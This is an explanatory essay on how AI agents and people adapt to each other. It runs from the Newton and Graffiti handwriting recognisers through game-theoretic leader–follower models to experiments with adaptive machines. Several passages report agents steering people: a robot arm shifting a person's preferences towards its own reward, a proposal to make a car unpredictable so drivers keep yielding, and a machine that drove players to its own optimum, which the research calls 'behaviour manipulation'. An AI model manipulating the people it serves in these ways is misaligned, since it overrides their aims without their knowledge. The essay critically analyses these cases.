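# Whether AI agents should adapt to people, train people, or share the adapting

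## Three designs and the terms needed to compare them

Human–agent adaptation is the process by which a person and a machine that chooses its own actions settle, over repeated encounters, into a way of working together. The machine, or agent, may be a robot holding one end of a load, a program on the person's team in a game, or an assistant that drafts text. Their habits rarely fit at the start, so the agent, the person, or both have to change. Engineers met this problem well before today's AI systems. In the 1990s, two companies sold the public handwriting recognition products that took nearly opposite approaches to it.

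### Newton and Graffiti

In the summer of 1993, Apple sold the Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer without a keyboard, from $799. Owners wrote on the screen by hand, and the software matched whole words against a dictionary of 10,000. Apple designed it to improve as it gathered samples of its owner's writing. *Apple’s Newton MessagePad It’s Hardly as Smart as Its Namesake* (Magid, 1993) reported that it read the reviewer's bad handwriting correctly 40 to 60% of the time. Experienced owners reported 75 to 99% accuracy after 10 to 15 days. One man who had used a Newton for many hours in a week reached 80% and needed six minutes to enter a name and address.

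People remember the Newton as a machine designed to adapt to its user, but according to Magid, owners also had to learn to write in a way the software could read.

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, thought his rivals had the wrong aim. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Hawkins* (2007), he describes them pursuing "walk-up accuracy", meaning that a stranger could pick up the pen, write, and get the right text. Palm's Graffiti, released in 1994, gave that up and prescribed a shape for each letter, almost always a single stroke. A line from left to right made a space, and an upward stroke made the next letter a capital. Hawkins compared Graffiti to the keyboard, which people master even though it takes months. Palm estimated that Graffiti would take about 20 minutes. O'Reilly's guidebook chapter *Typing Without a Keyboard* describes Palm's decision as training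 the user instead of the handheld.

The users did learn. In *The Immediate Usability of Graffiti*, MacKenzie and Zhang (1997) had 25 staff and students who had never used a pen computer write the alphabet five times from memory. After one minute with a chart of the letters, they got 86% right, weighted by how common each letter is in English. They got 97% after five minutes of practice, and 97% again a week later with no practice in between.

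These figures are for letters, while the Newton's appear to be for words. If errors are independent, 97% accuracy per letter leaves about 86% of five-letter words free of error (0.97 to the fifth power), within the range that experienced Newton owners claimed. The accuracy was therefore similar, but reaching it took five minutes rather than the Newton's ten days or more, though a test on the alphabet is easier than a day of note-taking.

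Graffiti also required less adapting from users than the guidebook suggests, because Palm's designers had already based much of the alphabet on ordinary writing before the product went on sale. MacKenzie and Zhang counted 21 of its 26 letters as matching an ordinary capital or small letter. Xerox's earlier single-stroke alphabet, Unistrokes, used quick straight lines for common letters and looked little like normal writing. MacKenzie and Zhang thought that having to learn it would put beginners off.

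The Computer History Museum's *The PalmPilot* records about a million sales in the first 18 months for Palm's own handheld, which used Graffiti, and lists the Newton among the failures. Apple (1998) ended Newton development in February of that year, saying it wanted to concentrate on the Macintosh. The PalmPilot also cost $299, fitted in a shirt pocket and synchronised with a desktop computer at the press of one button, so its sales can't be credited to Graffiti alone. Hawkins says that the product "wasn't all about Graffiti", and that about half the company had wanted a keyboard. The magazine editor Blickenstorfer, in *Palm retires Graffiti*, notes that Hewlett-Packard brought out a handheld with both Graffiti and a keyboard at about the same time, and it did not take off. Graffiti was even available for the Newton, as an add-on sold by Palm. The episode establishes that people will adapt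 to a machine when the lesson is short and the result reliable, but it does not show which design is best.

### Conventions and who gives way

A convention is a shared way of doing a task that works because both partners expect it, though another way could have worked too. A Graffiti letter is one example, since Palm could have chosen a different stroke for A. Lifting a heavy table with bent knees is not a convention, because lifting with straight legs is worse whatever one's partner does.

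Suppose Ana and Ben often carry tables through doors, and one of them must walk backwards. Ana represents the person and is used to walking forwards. Ben represents the agent.

If the agent follows, Ben notices Ana's habit and takes the backward end every time. If the agent leads, Ben walks forwards regardless, or explains why that is better, and Ana learns to go backwards. Some versions of this design fit the Stackelberg game, a model from game theory in which a leader chooses first and foresees the other player's reply. In shared adaptation, both change. Ben might try walking forwards and give way if Ana objects, while Ana becomes more willing to go backwards through the awkward doors. But both can give way at once and get stuck again, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor.

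Robotics researchers have put all three into one piece of mathematics. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, have the robot choose a policy, a rule from situations to actions, that makes its expected total reward as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi^R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R^R(x_t, a_t^R, a_t^H)\right]$$

Here x is the state of the world at each step t, the two a's are the actions of robot and human, and R^R is the robot's reward. The expectation runs over the ways the person might behave. Each design then follows from an assumption:

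- Set the robot's reward equal to the person's, which the robot does not know in advance, and the best policy is to estimate what the person prefers and serve it. The agent follows.
- Let the two rewards differ, and let the person's behaviour depend on what the robot has done before. Now the best policy steers the person towards the robot's way, so the agent leads.
- Add a hidden quantity for adaptability, the person's willingness to take up a strategy that the robot demonstrates. The robot makes a move, updates its estimate from the person's response, and either guides or gives way. This is shared adaptation.

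In that last case, the robot and the person share the adapting unequally. The robot's reward still defines which way of doing the task is better, and the person can only accept that way or resist it. Two colleagues working out a routine from scratch would also share the adapting, but more equally.

Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that the "co-" sometimes means "mutual" and sometimes only "collaborative". They also found papers that describe adaptation as mutual when only the agent changes. Adaptation is shared only if both the person and the agent change something.

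People can also confuse an agent that has learned with one that is still learning. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour during use. From December 1995, Apple shipped Newtons with a neural-network recogniser for printed letters, which engineers had trained on samples from many writers and then fixed. It worked far better than the original recogniser but did not adapt to its owner, so it was a learned agent but not an adaptive one. Any further adapting fell to the owner, who could find out by trial which shapes it read well.

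### Predictability and the cost of switching

A fixed recogniser at least behaves consistently. Most lists of what a machine teammate needs include predictability, meaning how well a person can foresee what the agent will do next. Klein, Woods and colleagues include it in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. The US National Academies, drawing on that article, warn that automation may become less predictable as it is made more adaptable. If Ben keeps revising his idea of what Ana wants, he has no steady habits for her to plan around. Adaptation also makes the pair's performance harder to measure. Time (2012) revisited an original MessagePad and found it hard to put a percentage on its accuracy, partly because the device was supposed to improve with use.

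Still, a partner can be both adaptive and predictable. If Ben always gives way at the first sign of reluctance, he is adaptive and Ana knows what he will do. Change causes problems when the other partner can't see the rule behind it.

Switching cost is the errors, time and effort involved in moving from one convention to another, even when the new one is as good. Palm's customers faced this in 2003, when Palm replaced its Graffiti alphabet with a system based on a competitor's recogniser. Xerox had sued over its patent on single-stroke writing, which a court later ruled invalid, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *palmOne beats Xerox*. According to the same firm's *Xerox lawsuit prompts Palm to abandon Graffiti*, Palm presented the new alphabet as more natural and easier for new users to learn. That may have been true, but people already fluent in Graffiti still had to learn a new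 system. One Palm owner, in a blog post called *Graffiti* (2003), judged the replacement not worth the learning curve and reinstalled the original. A single post can't show how common this reaction was, but a convention that is easiest for new users may be a nuisance to people who already know the old one.

### What changes, and how fast

So far the change has mostly been in behaviour, such as who walks backwards. Partners can also change the channel through which they communicate. Ana and Ben may keep their usual ends and just agree that "left" means Ana's left. Graffiti changed the channel too, by altering the strokes people used to enter a message without restricting what they could write.

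The third thing that can change is what the person wants, which raises harder questions. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a person using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The person initially prefers the left bottle, but the robot's reward favours the right one, perhaps because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The arm starts by moving straight ahead, and if the person's joystick movements begin to follow it, the robot steers towards the right bottle. In another of their models, the person's own reward can shift towards the robot's, and the robot may deliberately fail in order to teach the person.

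A person may move the joystick to the right for two different reasons. They may have learned that the right bottle is heavier, in which case they may still want what they wanted before, a tidy job. Or they may have given up a preference, no longer caring which bottle comes first because the machine keeps pulling the other way. Any score that counts satisfied preferences will also rise whether the agent serves the preference or the preference drifts towards what the agent was going to do anyway.

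Adaptation also happens at different speeds. Some adjustment happens within a session, as in the five minutes of Graffiti practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a definition of co-learning with two separate stages, in which partners first adapt their behaviour and then sustain what works through communication. In an hour-long experiment, researchers may see plenty of adjustment but learn almost nothing about whether it lasts. Over months, habits can become so ingrained that people stop noticing them, and unused skills can fade.

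With a software update, the maker changes how the agent behaves from one day to the next, although neither the agent nor the person has learned anything. To the person, this can look just like adaptation, but nothing they did caused it, and they cannot reverse it by adjusting their own behaviour.

### What counts as a better design

Researchers judge these pairings by several measures:

- joint performance, meaning what the pair achieves together, such as tables moved per hour or words entered per minute;
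- liking and trust, which usually come from questionnaires;
- the person's feeling of control, or sense of having caused what happened;
- unaided skill, meaning what the person can still do alone, which deskilling erodes;
- the distribution of effort, meaning who did the changing and how much time and trouble it took.

Performance and trust can favour different designs. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared three versions of the robot arm. One always helped the person towards the bottle the person preferred, one used shared adaptation, and one ignored the person and went for the bottle that its own reward favoured. The last necessarily performed best, because performance meant reaching that bottle, but it lost people's trust. Shared adaptation performed better than the version that only followed, and people trusted the two about equally. Someone choosing on performance alone would therefore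 pick the robot that ignores people, and someone choosing on trust alone would have no reason to prefer shared adaptation to following.

Liking may also depend on whose fault an error seems to be. Blickenstorfer recounts Hawkins's observation that people tolerate their own mistakes but get upset at a computer's. When Graffiti first appeared, *Graffiti Marks the Writing on the Wall* (1994), in the trade journal Pen-Based Computing, said that Graffiti users could no longer fairly blame the computer for mistakes, and that this shift would probably earn the system both praise and criticism. If Hawkins was right, two systems with the same error rate could get quite different ratings.

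Unaided skill is the easiest of the five to miss because it shows only when the machine is gone or has failed. A pair can score well for a year while the person's unaided skill declines. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats an old finding that the more advanced automation is, the less likely people are to have the manual skills they need when they must take over.

Each research method can assess only some of these measures. Game theory can show which design gives the higher payoff when the theorist specifies the players' aims in advance. A laboratory game measures points scored over an hour or so, and a questionnaire afterwards measures liking. Measuring loss of skill requires a longer trial and a test without the machine. Whether it is fair for one side to do most of the adapting is a moral question, though the answer depends on facts about effort. Combining the results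 into a single verdict would hide the disagreements, so each kind of evidence has to be weighed separately, with the measure and time span stated for each result.

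## Game theory: when it pays for the agent or the person to lead

Ana and Ben's trouble at the door is a game in the technical sense, because what each of them gets depends on what the other does. Game theory defines leading and following exactly, so we can calculate when either is worth the effort.

### What a leader gains

Call one player L and the other F, and write a for an action and u for a payoff. A best response is the action that serves a player best given what the other player does. For F it is

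$$BR_F(a_L) = \arg\max_{a_F}\ u_F(a_L, a_F)$$

In a Nash equilibrium each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone:

$$a_L^* \in BR_L(a_F^*) \quad \text{and} \quad a_F^* \in BR_F(a_L^*)$$

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, L leads. L chooses first and foresees how F will respond to each possible choice:

$$a_L^* \in \arg\max_{a_L}\ u_L\big(a_L, BR_F(a_L)\big)$$

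If F has several equally good responses, theorists usually assume that F picks the one that is best for the leader, as in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023).

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the payoffs below to show the advantage of leading. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
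|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader goes down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and goes left, so each gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium. But if the leader can commit to down before the follower moves, the follower does better by going right, and the leader gets 2.

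A promise to go down would not be enough. Once the follower had gone right, the leader would gain another point by going up instead, and a follower who foresees this will ignore the promise. A machine can be a more credible leader than a person here, because its program may lack the option of backing out.

The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture of up and down. If the leader plays up with a 49% chance and down with a 51% chance, the follower still prefers right, and the leader's expected payoff is 2.49. The follower's expected payoff is 0.51, about half of what the follower got when nobody led or when the leader committed to down. The leader's gain is therefore a poor guide to whether the follower has gained or lost.

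Leading can also hurt the leader. In Conitzer's example, a rock-paper-scissors player who commits to rock will lose if the opponent knows. Committing to the best available random mix of moves never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, provided that a follower with equally good responses picks the one the leader prefers. An agent that leads with one fixed routine has no such guarantee when the person wants something different.

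### When both want the same outcome

Ana and Ben both want the table through the door. Suppose they share a single payoff u, both know it, and whoever follows responds well. The leader then picks the action that allows the best joint result, and the follower completes it:

$$\max_{a_L}\ \max_{a_F}\ u(a_L, a_F) = \max_{a_L,\, a_F}\ u(a_L, a_F)$$

The right-hand side is the same whether the agent or the person leads, so either leader brings the pair to the best joint outcome. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) write in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that when players have a common interest, the best equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium. So with full knowledge and no history, the payoffs give no reason to prefer one leader to the other. The reasons have to come from what the equation leaves out: who knows the payoffs, how much is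 lost by leaving an existing convention, and who bears that loss.

Partners who share every goal can still fail to coordinate if nobody leads. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that most real problems have several equilibria even when the robot and the person have identical rewards, and that without some signal neither can know which equilibrium the other will choose. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, analyzed a case with two software agents that cannot talk to each other. Each pair of actions corresponds to a cell in a payoff table, and both agents receive the number in that cell.

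| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **A plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **A plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has settled in the top left cell, worth 25. If either one switches actions alone, the payoff drops to 10 or less, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The bottom right cell, worth 40, is also a Nash equilibrium. B may stay with b0 because it does not know all the payoffs or does not trust A to switch too.

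If B always makes the best response to A's previous action, A can jump straight to a2 and accept 0 for one round, after which B plays b2 and the pair earns 40 every round. A can also play a1 first, which earns the pair 10 and then 33 before the 40s begin. This route takes one round longer but loses less overall. Stone and colleagues calculate a total shortfall of 52 points against a steady 40, compared with 55 for the jump. By either route, the pair has more than made up its losses by the third round after A's first move.

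How soon leading benefits A depends on B's memory. If B responds to the average of A's last four actions, A gets 0 for two rounds before b2 becomes B's best response, and the jump takes six rounds to benefit A. If B never adapts, A can do no better than to keep playing a0, which in the terms used here means A should follow.

### A worked example with a person

A person is harder to predict than B. In an invented example, the person's convention earns the pair 6 points a round, the agent's earns 10, and the two will work together for N rounds. If the agent follows the person's convention, they earn 6N points.

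If the agent leads, the two get in each other's way for five rounds and earn nothing. After that, the person switches with probability p and each remaining round earns 10. Otherwise the agent gives in and each remaining round earns 6. On average, leading earns

$$(N-5)\,[10p + 6(1-p)] = (N-5)(6+4p)$$

This is more than 6N when

$$p > \frac{7.5}{N-5}$$

With ten rounds, leading is never worthwhile, because the probability that the person switches would have to reach 1.5, which is impossible. With 20 rounds, the person must be more likely than not to switch. With 100 rounds, a chance of about 8% is enough.

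So far the calculations have left out what a person loses by switching. The first loss is 20 points for the effort of learning the new way. The second is 30 points lost later, when the person is out of step with other partners who have kept the old convention. The table gives the chance of switching above which leading is worthwhile.

| Rounds together | Score only | With 20 points of effort | With a further 30 points lost elsewhere |
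|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | never | never |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | never |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With both costs included, leading takes more than 25 rounds to pay off, even if everyone switches. Over 100 rounds, the costs hardly matter because the pair has so much time to recover them.

A designer who measures only the score will overlook these losses, since the person bears them. With 20 rounds and a 60% chance that the person switches, leading raises the average score from 120 to 126, so on score alone the agent should lead. But the person spends 12 points of effort on average and loses another 18 with later partners. If an employer collects the score and an employee bears the losses, the employer gains 6 points and the employee loses 30.

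A person's willingness to switch also doesn't prove that the agent was right to lead. Suppose the game still lasts 20 rounds, switching deducts the full 50 points, and the person cares about the pair's total after deductions. By round six, the pair has earned nothing and can't change the earlier rounds. Switching now would earn 150 points minus the 50, while holding out would earn 90, so switching is the best response. But the pair then finishes with 100 points, when it would have had 120 if the agent had followed from the start.

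The five bad rounds account for most of the loss, and a designer can try to reduce their number. If the agent could explain its approach and lose only one round, the threshold for a 20-round partnership would fall from 0.50 to about 0.08 on score alone, or to 0.23 with both costs included. Whether people learn that quickly from an explanation is an empirical question.

Shared adaptation can also limit the loss by having the agent give up early on people who won't switch. Suppose those who will eventually switch still need five rounds but show some sign of it in the first, perhaps by hesitating, and the agent gives in to everyone else after that round. Over 20 rounds, leading then scores higher than following if more than one person in six is willing to switch. This assumes the agent always reads the sign correctly, which is optimistic.

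All of these sums also depend on the agent's convention being worth 10. If it is worth 7, leading for 20 rounds loses even when everyone switches. An agent that doesn't know what the person wants can't be sure of the figure.

### Assistance games and the case for following

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that ignorance into a formal argument for following. In their game, which later researchers call an assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same reward:

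$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

The state of the world is now s, the a's are actions as before, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ and has to infer θ from what the person does.

Because the robot and the person share the reward, the robot gains by learning what the person wants, and the person gains by teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot does not need to remember the whole history.

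This kind of following still requires the person to adapt. In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot alone makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot would infer that the person wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 points in the demonstration and gains about 4 in the batch.

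Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if that means doing the task less well. They compared instructive demonstrations with expert ones on a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, and the robot did better after the instructive ones on every measure. But a program played the person, and teaching took the program no effort. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises the concern that real people may find it easier just to do the task well. To teach the robot in the best way, they have to think about how it learns as well as about the task.

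The agent and the person also need to agree on what an action means. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a block-building task in which the person has one of two target shapes in mind and can put the next block at the side or on top. The robot can learn something about the target from a block at the side only if the person would have been less likely to put it there when building the other shape. The robot therefore needs to know how the person would place blocks for each shape, which is itself a convention that someone has to learn.

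In their 2016 game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies for the person and the agent as if someone could program both in advance. They say this is not feasible with a real person, and they leave the question of how the two would coordinate on those policies to future work.

Ten years later, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues produced the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for a repeated version. The person's goal may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. The person uses a learning method to work out a joint plan for both partners and rarely changes it, while the assistant uses another to keep adjusting to the current plan. The pair's losses come mainly from imperfections in the plan and from the time the assistant needs to catch up after each change.

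The pair can count on earning about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks as they play more rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. Their formulas imply that halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, ignoring slowly growing terms. If the partners share a little of the adapting at the start by agreeing on a code the person can use to announce a new plan, the assistant has much less to guess, and halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds.

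No person would run the human half of this method, so the result shows what a pair could achieve rather than what people actually do. It still suggests that one partner should change fairly little while the other adapts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that, in some games, players reach a Stackelberg equilibrium when one learns more steadily than the other. If that finding carries over to people, a designer could decide who leads just by choosing how fast the agent learns. Experimenters have studied a similar question by having people play a quadratic game against adaptive machines.

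An agent that follows needs a good model of the person, just as one that leads does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to building houses in Minecraft, where the assistant does not know which house the person has in mind. A standard learning method could easily build a known house but did poorly at helping with an unknown one. The new algorithm did better by separating prediction from action, but it still requires a model of how a person will respond to its actions.

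### When the robot knows more

The case for the robot following the person weakens when the robot knows something the person doesn't. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a person and a robot clearing a table of cups and bottles. The bottle farthest from the robot is full of water and too heavy for it to lift. The person does not know this and so has no reason to empty the bottle first.

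If the robot stays idle, the person clears two cups and the pair scores 2. If the robot goes for both bottles and the person has not prepared, the pair scores 0. If the person has emptied the bottle and moved the bin, the pair scores 4. The robot knows these payoffs from the start. The person chooses the best response to their current beliefs and, after seeing the result of a robot action, learns that action's true payoffs with some probability.

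Nikolaidis and colleagues set that probability at 0.9 and the number of rounds at three. With those values, the robot should go for both bottles at once, even though it will fail in the first round. That round earns 0, but the next two earn 3.6 and 3.96 on average, for a total of about 7.6. Staying idle for all three rounds earns 6. If there were only two rounds, the robot should stay idle, because that would earn 4, while teaching the person this way would earn 3.6.

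The robot should also teach early. For the versions in which it can tell whether the person has learned, Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that the best policy never abandons the best action the person already understands to teach a better one. If the better action was worth teaching, the robot should have taught it sooner, when more rounds were left to benefit from it.

They note that if both partners knew the payoffs, they would play the best pair of actions in every round. The robot leads here only because it knows about the bottle, just as the person leads in an assistance game only because the person knows the goal. In many real pairs, each partner knows something the other doesn't. Ana knows where she wants the table, for example, and Ben knows how much he can lift. It would be odd for either of them to lead the whole job, but Ana could decide where the table goes and Ben could decide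 how they carry it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list games with private knowledge on both sides as an extension still to be worked out.

### Conflicting aims and changing roles

An autonomous car and a nearby human driver may have different goals. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual Stackelberg model of their interaction, in which the car picks a whole sequence of movements after calculating how the driver will respond to each one. The turns are a simplification, because the two really act at the same time. In the paper's own set-up, the car gets more reward when the driver slows down, while the driver is rewarded for making progress.

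The model assumes that a driver responds to the same manoeuvre in the same way every time, but in Sagheb and colleagues' driving tests, people yielded less often as they learned what to expect. The researchers therefore suggest making the car harder to anticipate, for example by adding small random variations to its movements or by leaving the driver unsure how much weight it gives to avoiding a collision.

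Unpredictable behavior by a self-driving car may keep drivers yielding to it, but people want a teammate they can predict. Such behavior makes sense only if the car and the driver have conflicting goals. When they share a payoff, a follower who can't predict the leader's action will respond worse, and both will lose.

Some newer models don't fix who leads and who follows. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) considers an autonomous car and a human driver approaching an intersection, where either can take either role. A follower prepares for the worst the other might do, which in practice means yielding. A leader expects the other to yield and goes ahead. Both may try to lead, or both may hang back.

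Each side estimates whether the other is leading or following by comparing the other's movements with what a leader or a follower would have done, then tends to take the opposite role. The car takes this into account when planning, because moving like a leader now can make the driver more likely to yield a moment later. It also plans for the possibility that the driver won't yield. He and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, which shows that it works if drivers change roles the way the model assumes, but not whether real drivers do.

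Leading can also be a matter of degree. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) uses a dominance parameter to divide the effort of avoiding a collision between a human and a robot heading to their destinations. At 0.05, the human walks straight ahead and the robot makes a long detour. At 0.5, they share the effort more equally. A designer using this model has to set each side's share of the detour explicitly, while other models leave it implicit.

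### What the models assume about people

Assuming that a person makes the best response means assuming that they notice what the agent is doing, understand the payoffs well enough, and act on them. Some models allow for error. Stone and colleagues let the teammate act at random with a fixed probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected the person to be, and found that a middling expectation worked best. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same perfect action. In both cases, the designer still has to know roughly what kind of mistakes people make.

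In the worked example, p is fixed, but over time people may also respond to the agent's strategy. Someone who remembers that the agent gave in after five rounds last time has a reason to wait it out this time, especially if switching is hard work. Giving in to stubborn people may therefore teach others to be stubborn too.

In the 2016 assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, never change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round but fix the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds in the worst possible way. Yet a machine may shift people's preferences, as the robot arm might with the two bottles, and payoffs alone can't determine whether it is acceptable for a designer to allow that.

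Finally, the models require an assumption about how long the partnership will last. Nikolaidis and colleagues give their robot the exact number of rounds, and Stone and colleagues assume there are enough rounds. An uncertain ending is less of a problem than it seems, because the occasional very long partnership makes up for the ones that end early. If the partnership in the worked example has a 5% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 20 rounds on average, and the threshold on score alone is about 0.44 instead of 0.50.

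A wrong estimate of the average does more harm. An agent that expects 100 rounds will lead even if the person has only a 30% chance of switching. If the maker then changes how the agent works after ten rounds, the pair will have earned 36 points on average, compared with 60 if the agent had followed.

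## Game experiments with people and adaptive machines

Game theorists assume that people respond well to whatever a machine does. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested this assumption in three online experiments, reporting 20 participants in each. Scientific Reports published the work in August 2025.

Each participant moved a cursor left or right with a mouse or touchscreen, and a black bar on the screen grew or shrank. The task was to keep the bar as small as possible. Its height showed the square root of a cost, which depended on the cursor's position h and on a number m that the machine chose and the screen never displayed:

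$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

The machine had a cost of its own:

$$c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

Lower numbers are better here, unlike the payoffs in the games above. The person's cost is zero when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, while the machine's is zero only when both are 0. Their aims therefore differ but are not completely opposed, which makes them more like the car and the driver at the intersection than like Ana and Ben. The machine could observe the cursor but had no access to the person's cost function and did not estimate it.

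### From holding still to following

In the first experiment, the machine kept moving its number towards whatever was cheapest for it at the cursor's current position. With this cost function, the cheapest value of m is simply h. The machine therefore updated its number 60 times a second by the rule

$$m_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,m + \alpha h$$

where the adaptation rate α is the fraction of the gap that it closes each time. At a rate of 1, the machine matches the cursor at once, so m = h. At 0.003, it takes about four seconds to close half the gap. At 0, it doesn't move at all, and the researchers held it at −0.2, which is its part of the Nash equilibrium. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates, in random order.

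If the machine stays at −0.2, the person's best position is also −0.2. If it follows instantly, the person is in effect choosing both numbers at once, and their cost becomes

$$c_H(h,h) = \tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

People's average position was statistically indistinguishable from the theory's predictions, which were −0.2 with the fixed machine and 0.2 with the instant follower. As the rate rose, play shifted from −0.2 towards 0.2.

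The machine's speed matters because it affects what the person sees after a move. Suppose both players are at −0.2 and the person tries moving the cursor to 0.2. The person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.224 until the machine follows, then falls to 0.080. The person never sees the bar rise if the machine follows instantly, but with a slow machine they see their move make things worse and have good reason to go back. Stone and colleagues' software agent could accept a bad round to reach a better outcome because it knew the payoffs, but these people had only the bar to guide them.

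### Planning on the person's reactions

In the second experiment, the machine followed a reaction rule, m = Lh plus a constant, where the slope L sets how far it moves for each unit the cursor moves. It revised the rule ten times, in four steps:

1. Play m = Lh for 20 seconds, starting with L = 1, and record the median positions.
2. Play the same rule for another 20 seconds with a constant added.
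3. Divide the change in h by the change in m, to estimate how far the person moves for each unit the machine moves.
4. Calculate which slope would be cheapest for the machine if that estimate held, and begin again with it.

At L = 1, a person who responds optimally moves the cursor 0.2 to the left for each unit the machine moves to the right. Since the machine's cost is lower when the cursor is nearer the centre, the calculation raises L to about 1.17. But the new rule's steeper slope lets the person pull the machine further towards 0.7, where they want it, so they move the cursor further right. In theory, the process settles at a slope of about 1.35, with h near 0.28 and m near 0.37.

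Economists call such a point a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. A conjecture is one player's estimate of how the other will react. At this equilibrium, both conjectures are correct, and each player's rule is the best one given that player's conjecture.

The machine's estimates matched the theory in every round, but its predicted cost still more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.043. Step 4 treats the person's reaction as fixed, although that reaction depends on the machine's own rule. Both players' final reaction rules were close to the predicted ones. Their average final positions had moved towards the predicted point but still differed from it (P = 0.02).

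### Steering by trial and error

The third machine played m = Lh for 20 seconds, then a slightly different slope for another 20, and compared its own cost in the two trials. It then changed L in whichever direction had given the lower cost, without estimating the person's reactions. It started from m = h and did this ten times, which took less than seven minutes of play.

The theory predicts that L will fall to 5/11. At that slope, the two terms that would reward the person for moving off centre cancel out, leaving

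$$c_H = 0.096 + 0.397h^2$$

The bar grows whichever way the person moves the cursor, so the best they can do is leave it at 0, where the machine's cost function is zero. This is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower rather than to a single action. For example, an employer leads in this way by announcing a bonus scheme.

People's cursors moved from around 0.2 towards 0. Chasnov and colleagues found no significant difference between the final positions and the machine's optimum, but the P values were only 0.06 and 0.07, and the slope had not quite reached 5/11. The sample may also have been smaller than 20, because the ratio of the published t statistics to the effect sizes implies about ten people. The evidence is therefore stronger that the machine shifted people's behaviour than that it reached its exact target. In further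 runs, the machine got close when it started from an unresponsive rule and when the researchers gave it nine different targets in turn.

Chasnov's dissertation, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (2024), calls this result behaviour manipulation. For each rule the machine tried, people found roughly the cursor position that was best for them, so they were not making mistakes. Playing better would not have protected them, because a more skilful player would have found the centre sooner. To resist, they would have had to accept a taller bar for a while so that the machine learned something different, and nothing on the screen suggested that this was possible.

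### Who gained

The costs below come from putting the predicted positions into the two published functions, so they are not measured averages.

| What the machine did | h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held still (Nash) | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Followed instantly (human-led Stackelberg) | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Planned on the person's reactions (predicted end point) | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
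| Steered to its own optimum (reverse Stackelberg) | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

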